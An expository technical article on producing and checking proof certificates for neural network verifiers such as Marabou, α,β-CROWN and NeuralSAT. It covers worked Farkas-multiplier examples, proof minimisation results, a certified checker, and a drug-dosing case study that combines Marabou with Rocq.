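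*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on small networks that contain planted counterexamples. The counterexamples have to be hard to find, because many verifiers run an attack first and would otherwise answer "sat" without running their proof code. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it for the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every instance in the benchmark was satisfiable, so an "unsat" answer probably meant a bug.

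A verifier that passes such a test may still be unsound on other networks. The designers also tested the planted counterexamples against only some attacks, mainly two common ones, so a better attack could find them and make the benchmark useless until someone plants new counterexamples.

### A certificate for Property A

A user can have the solver produce a proof of each "unsat" answer instead of testing the solver. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proof production to Marabou and knew of no earlier network verifier that had it. Their proof is a tree that follows the solver's search. Each inner node is a case split, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers which, by Farkas' lemma, shows that the linear constraints at that leaf contradict each other.

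For Property A, the tree starts from the five equations of the simplex example, with every term moved to the left:

1. x1 − x2 − z1 = 0
2. r1 − x1 + x2 − d1 = 0
3. r2 − x2 − d2 = 0
4. r3 + x2 − d3 = 0
5. r1 + r2 − r3 − y = 0

Each d is a ReLU's output minus its input, so it is never negative and is 0 when the ReLU is active. The known bounds are 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and y > 1, and every r and d is at least 0.

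The proof also needs one fact that no combination of these equations and bounds can supply. The second ReLU receives x2, which is at least 0, so it is active and d2 ≤ 0. The certificate lists this as a lemma, together with the bound that causes it and the ReLU rule that justifies it. One split on the first ReLU then gives two leaves:

| Leaf | Bounds added by the split | Multipliers for equations 1 to 5 | Resulting equation |
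|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | z1 ≤ 0, r1 ≤ 0 | 0, 0, −1, 0, 1 | r1 + x2 + d2 − r3 − y = 0 |
| First ReLU active | z1 ≥ 0, d1 ≤ 0 | 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 | x1 + d1 + d2 − r3 − y = 0 |

A reader can check both leaves by hand. In the inactive leaf, equation 5 minus equation 3 gives the equation in the last column. In that equation, r1 and d2 are at most 0, x2 is at most 1, −r3 is at most 0 and −y is below −1. The left side is therefore below 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the equation can't hold. In the active leaf, subtracting equation 2 as well replaces r1 + x2 with x1 + d1, and since x1 is at most 1, the left side is again below 0. The two leaves together cover every value of z1, so the query has no solution.

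The same certificate fails for Property B. There, −y is only known to be below −0.9, so the left side can be almost 0.1. Since 0 is also a possible value, a checker would reject the proof.

### Building and reading the proof

A solver tightens bounds many thousands of times during a search, and most of those bounds aren't needed for the final contradiction. So instead of storing a proof for each bound, Isac and colleagues keep two lists of multipliers for every variable, one justifying its current lower bound and the other its current upper bound. When an equation gives a tighter bound, the solver combines the lists for the bounds it used and adds the equation's multipliers.

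A contradiction appears when a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. The difference between the two bounds' lists of multipliers is then the proof for the leaf. In the active leaf above, the solver derives y ≤ 1 with the multipliers 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1. The opposing bound, y > 1, is part of the query and its multipliers are all zero, so the difference is the list in the table.

Some bounds that follow from a ReLU have no such list. For example, if r = ReLU(z) and r is at most 5, then z is at most 5. The solver stores these bounds as lemmas and then treats them as if they were part of the query. The rules for deriving them have to be fixed in advance so that the checker can recognize them.

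The checker is a separate program that works through the tree from the top:

1. It compares the equations, bounds and ReLUs at the root with the original query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two children are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, and adds their bounds.
3. It confirms that each lemma follows from its cause by a permitted rule.
4. At each leaf, it combines the equations with the given multipliers and confirms that the left side is always negative.

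The checker never searches or pivots, and it needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable than the solver's. It confirms only that the query at the root has no solution, so it would not detect a wrongly negated post-condition.

### What proofs cost

Isac and colleagues tested 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou answered 113 with "unsat". The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and 77 failed the check. These failures were spread over 16 queries, most of which had only a few. The researchers gave each failed leaf to the SMT solver cvc5, which proved all 77 unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds each. Marabou's answers were therefore right despite errors in its multipliers, which were probably caused by rounding. General SMT solvers can't handle whole ACAS Xu queries, but after enough splits the remaining problems are easy for them, so they can repair a proof that a faster verifier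 has almost finished.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving. The overhead was low partly because the researchers switched off the bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplified each query before it started producing a proof, and the certificate didn't cover that step.

The size of the proofs is a larger problem. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. In a later experiment on ACAS Xu, the average proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, counting those for both leaves and lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* presents two ways to shorten these proofs.

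**Removing unused lemmas.** The program starts at a leaf, finds the bounds used in the leaf's combined equation, and marks the lemmas that produced them. It repeats this for each marked lemma, then deletes the unmarked ones. In the running example, a solver would probably also learn that the third ReLU is inactive, so r3 ≤ 0. Both leaves use only r3 ≥ 0, so the program can delete this lemma.

If the left side of a leaf's equation is far below 0, the proof may still hold with looser bounds. Suppose the post-condition were y ≤ 3. The left side in the active leaf would then be below 1 − 3 = −2. Without the lemma d2 ≤ 0, the ranges of r2 and x2 would still give d2 ≤ 1, so the left side would be below −1 and the lemma would be unnecessary. Property A has no such slack, so its proof needs the lemma.

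The table shows averages before and after minimisation, for the variant that also considers how many other lemmas each lemma depends on:

| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers | Checking time (seconds) | Solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66 → 8 | 266 → 288 |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,493 | 14 → 3 | 87 → 105 |
| Digit classifier, 7 layers of 250 ReLUs | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | 1,278 → 1,406 |
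| Small network with max-pooling | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 | 61 → 60 |

Checking a proof can take longer than finding it, as it did for the digit classifier's original proofs. Minimising those proofs cut the checking time to about a quarter of the solving time.

Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. With 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82. With only the first method, it never ran out of memory and proved 107. The second method left more queries unsolved because of its extra work and bookkeeping. Marabou is still far slower than the best tools in the 2026 competition, which settled every ACAS Xu instance but gave no certificates.

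### Proving the checker correct

With a proof certificate, the user has to trust the checker instead of the verifier. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that computes in floating point, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, so it could in principle make the kind of error it is supposed to catch.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the query at its root has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. For a leaf, it needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. For a split, it shows that any solution of the parent also satisfies the bounds of at least one child.

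Desmartin and colleagues compared Marabou's own checker with the Imandra checker on 456 proofs from two networks, one with 137 ReLUs and one with 32. Both checkers accepted every proof. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds on average to solve a query, its own checker took at most 0.03 seconds, and the Imandra checker took about 25 seconds. Exact arithmetic explains part of the gap between the checkers. Desmartin and colleagues also attribute it to their data structures, which stored the mostly empty lists of multipliers in full.

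The experiment left out proofs larger than 5 megabytes and switched off lemmas derived from ReLUs. Without the lemma d2 ≤ 0, the certificate for Property A would need another split, on the second ReLU. For larger networks, where such lemmas save many splits, switching them off could make proofs much longer.

### Proofs from GPU-based verifiers

The fastest verifiers don't solve linear programs by pivoting, so they have no simplex table to read multipliers from. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes a partial solution for two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The modified tools record only the ReLU phases assumed in each closed branch. A checker of about 800 lines first confirms that the branches cover every case. It then writes each branch as a mixed-integer program and uses the commercial solver Gurobi to confirm that the program has no solution.

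The researchers tested this on 400 true robustness specifications for 16 image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for solving and checking together. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363, while Marabou with its own checker completed 70. On convolutional networks, NeuralSAT completed 177 and Marabou completed 1. The proofs are short, with a median of 36 branches for NeuralSAT and 180 for α,β-CROWN.

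The proofs that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can supply are short because they only list cases, and the checker has to redo the arithmetic. A small program could not confirm them with addition and multiplication alone. The checker uses Gurobi, so the user no longer has to trust the GPU code but does have to trust Gurobi, which rounds its calculations. The researchers suggest using several solvers to guard against its errors. The checker also supports only ReLU networks and cannot handle the skip connections common in image classifiers.

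Linear bound propagation could supply this evidence too, because its bounds are also weighted sums of inequalities. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, defines a certificate for such a bound as a list of multipliers, none of them negative. The bound of 1.5 for the running example is an instance. When x2 is at least 0, the output is at most r1 + x2, and three inequalities are enough:

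- r1 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1/2, the upper line of the triangle, with multiplier 1
- x1 ≤ 1, with multiplier 1/2
- x2 ≤ 1, with multiplier 1/2

Their weighted sum is r1 + x2 ≤ 1.5. A full proof must also justify the triangle, which depends on the bounds −1 and 1 for the ReLU's input. In a deep network, those bounds need certificates of their own. Gokavarapu proves that such certificates combine soundly across splits, but gives no experimental results.

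*TorchLean* (2026), a project that formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, works on bounds of this type. In February 2026 its developers were still rebuilding the rest of α,β-CROWN in Lean, including the tuning of slopes and the branch-and-bound search. The competition gives tool developers little incentive to add proofs quickly, since it awards the same points for an "unsat" answer with or without one.

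### Solver results inside proof assistants

A verified network is often one part of a larger system, and a proof about the whole system has to use the solver's answer. In *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), for example, a neural network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The goal is to prove that the concentration stays below a safe limit however many doses the patient gets.

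A network verifier can't handle this directly, because the drug's concentration follows exponential curves and the number of doses has no limit. Sirman and colleagues therefore split the proof in two:

- **For the network:** whenever the current concentration is within the limit, the concentration plus the peak that the next dose adds is also within the limit. For a given patient, the peak is a constant times the dose, so this is a linear specification, and Marabou checks it.
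- **For the system:** if the network has this property, the concentration never exceeds the limit. Sirman and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of doses in the proof assistant Rocq.

The specification language Vehicle connects the two parts by generating both the queries for Marabou and a matching statement for Rocq from a single text. Rocq accepts that statement as an axiom, without proof. If Marabou's "unsat" were wrong, Rocq would still accept the whole argument, and the guarantee for the patient could be false.

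Other assumptions remain. The constant that turns a dose into a peak contains exponentials, which are generally irrational, so a separate program computes rational bounds for them and passes the bounds to Vehicle. The theorem also assumes a simplified patient whose body is a single compartment, and the network was trained on synthetic data.

A checker that runs inside the proof assistant could replace the axiom with a theorem. Desmartin and colleagues hope their work will lead to this, since several proof assistants already use SMT solvers in the same way. Marabou would then only have to find the certificate, and an error in its search could make the proof fail but couldn't cause a false specification to be accepted.
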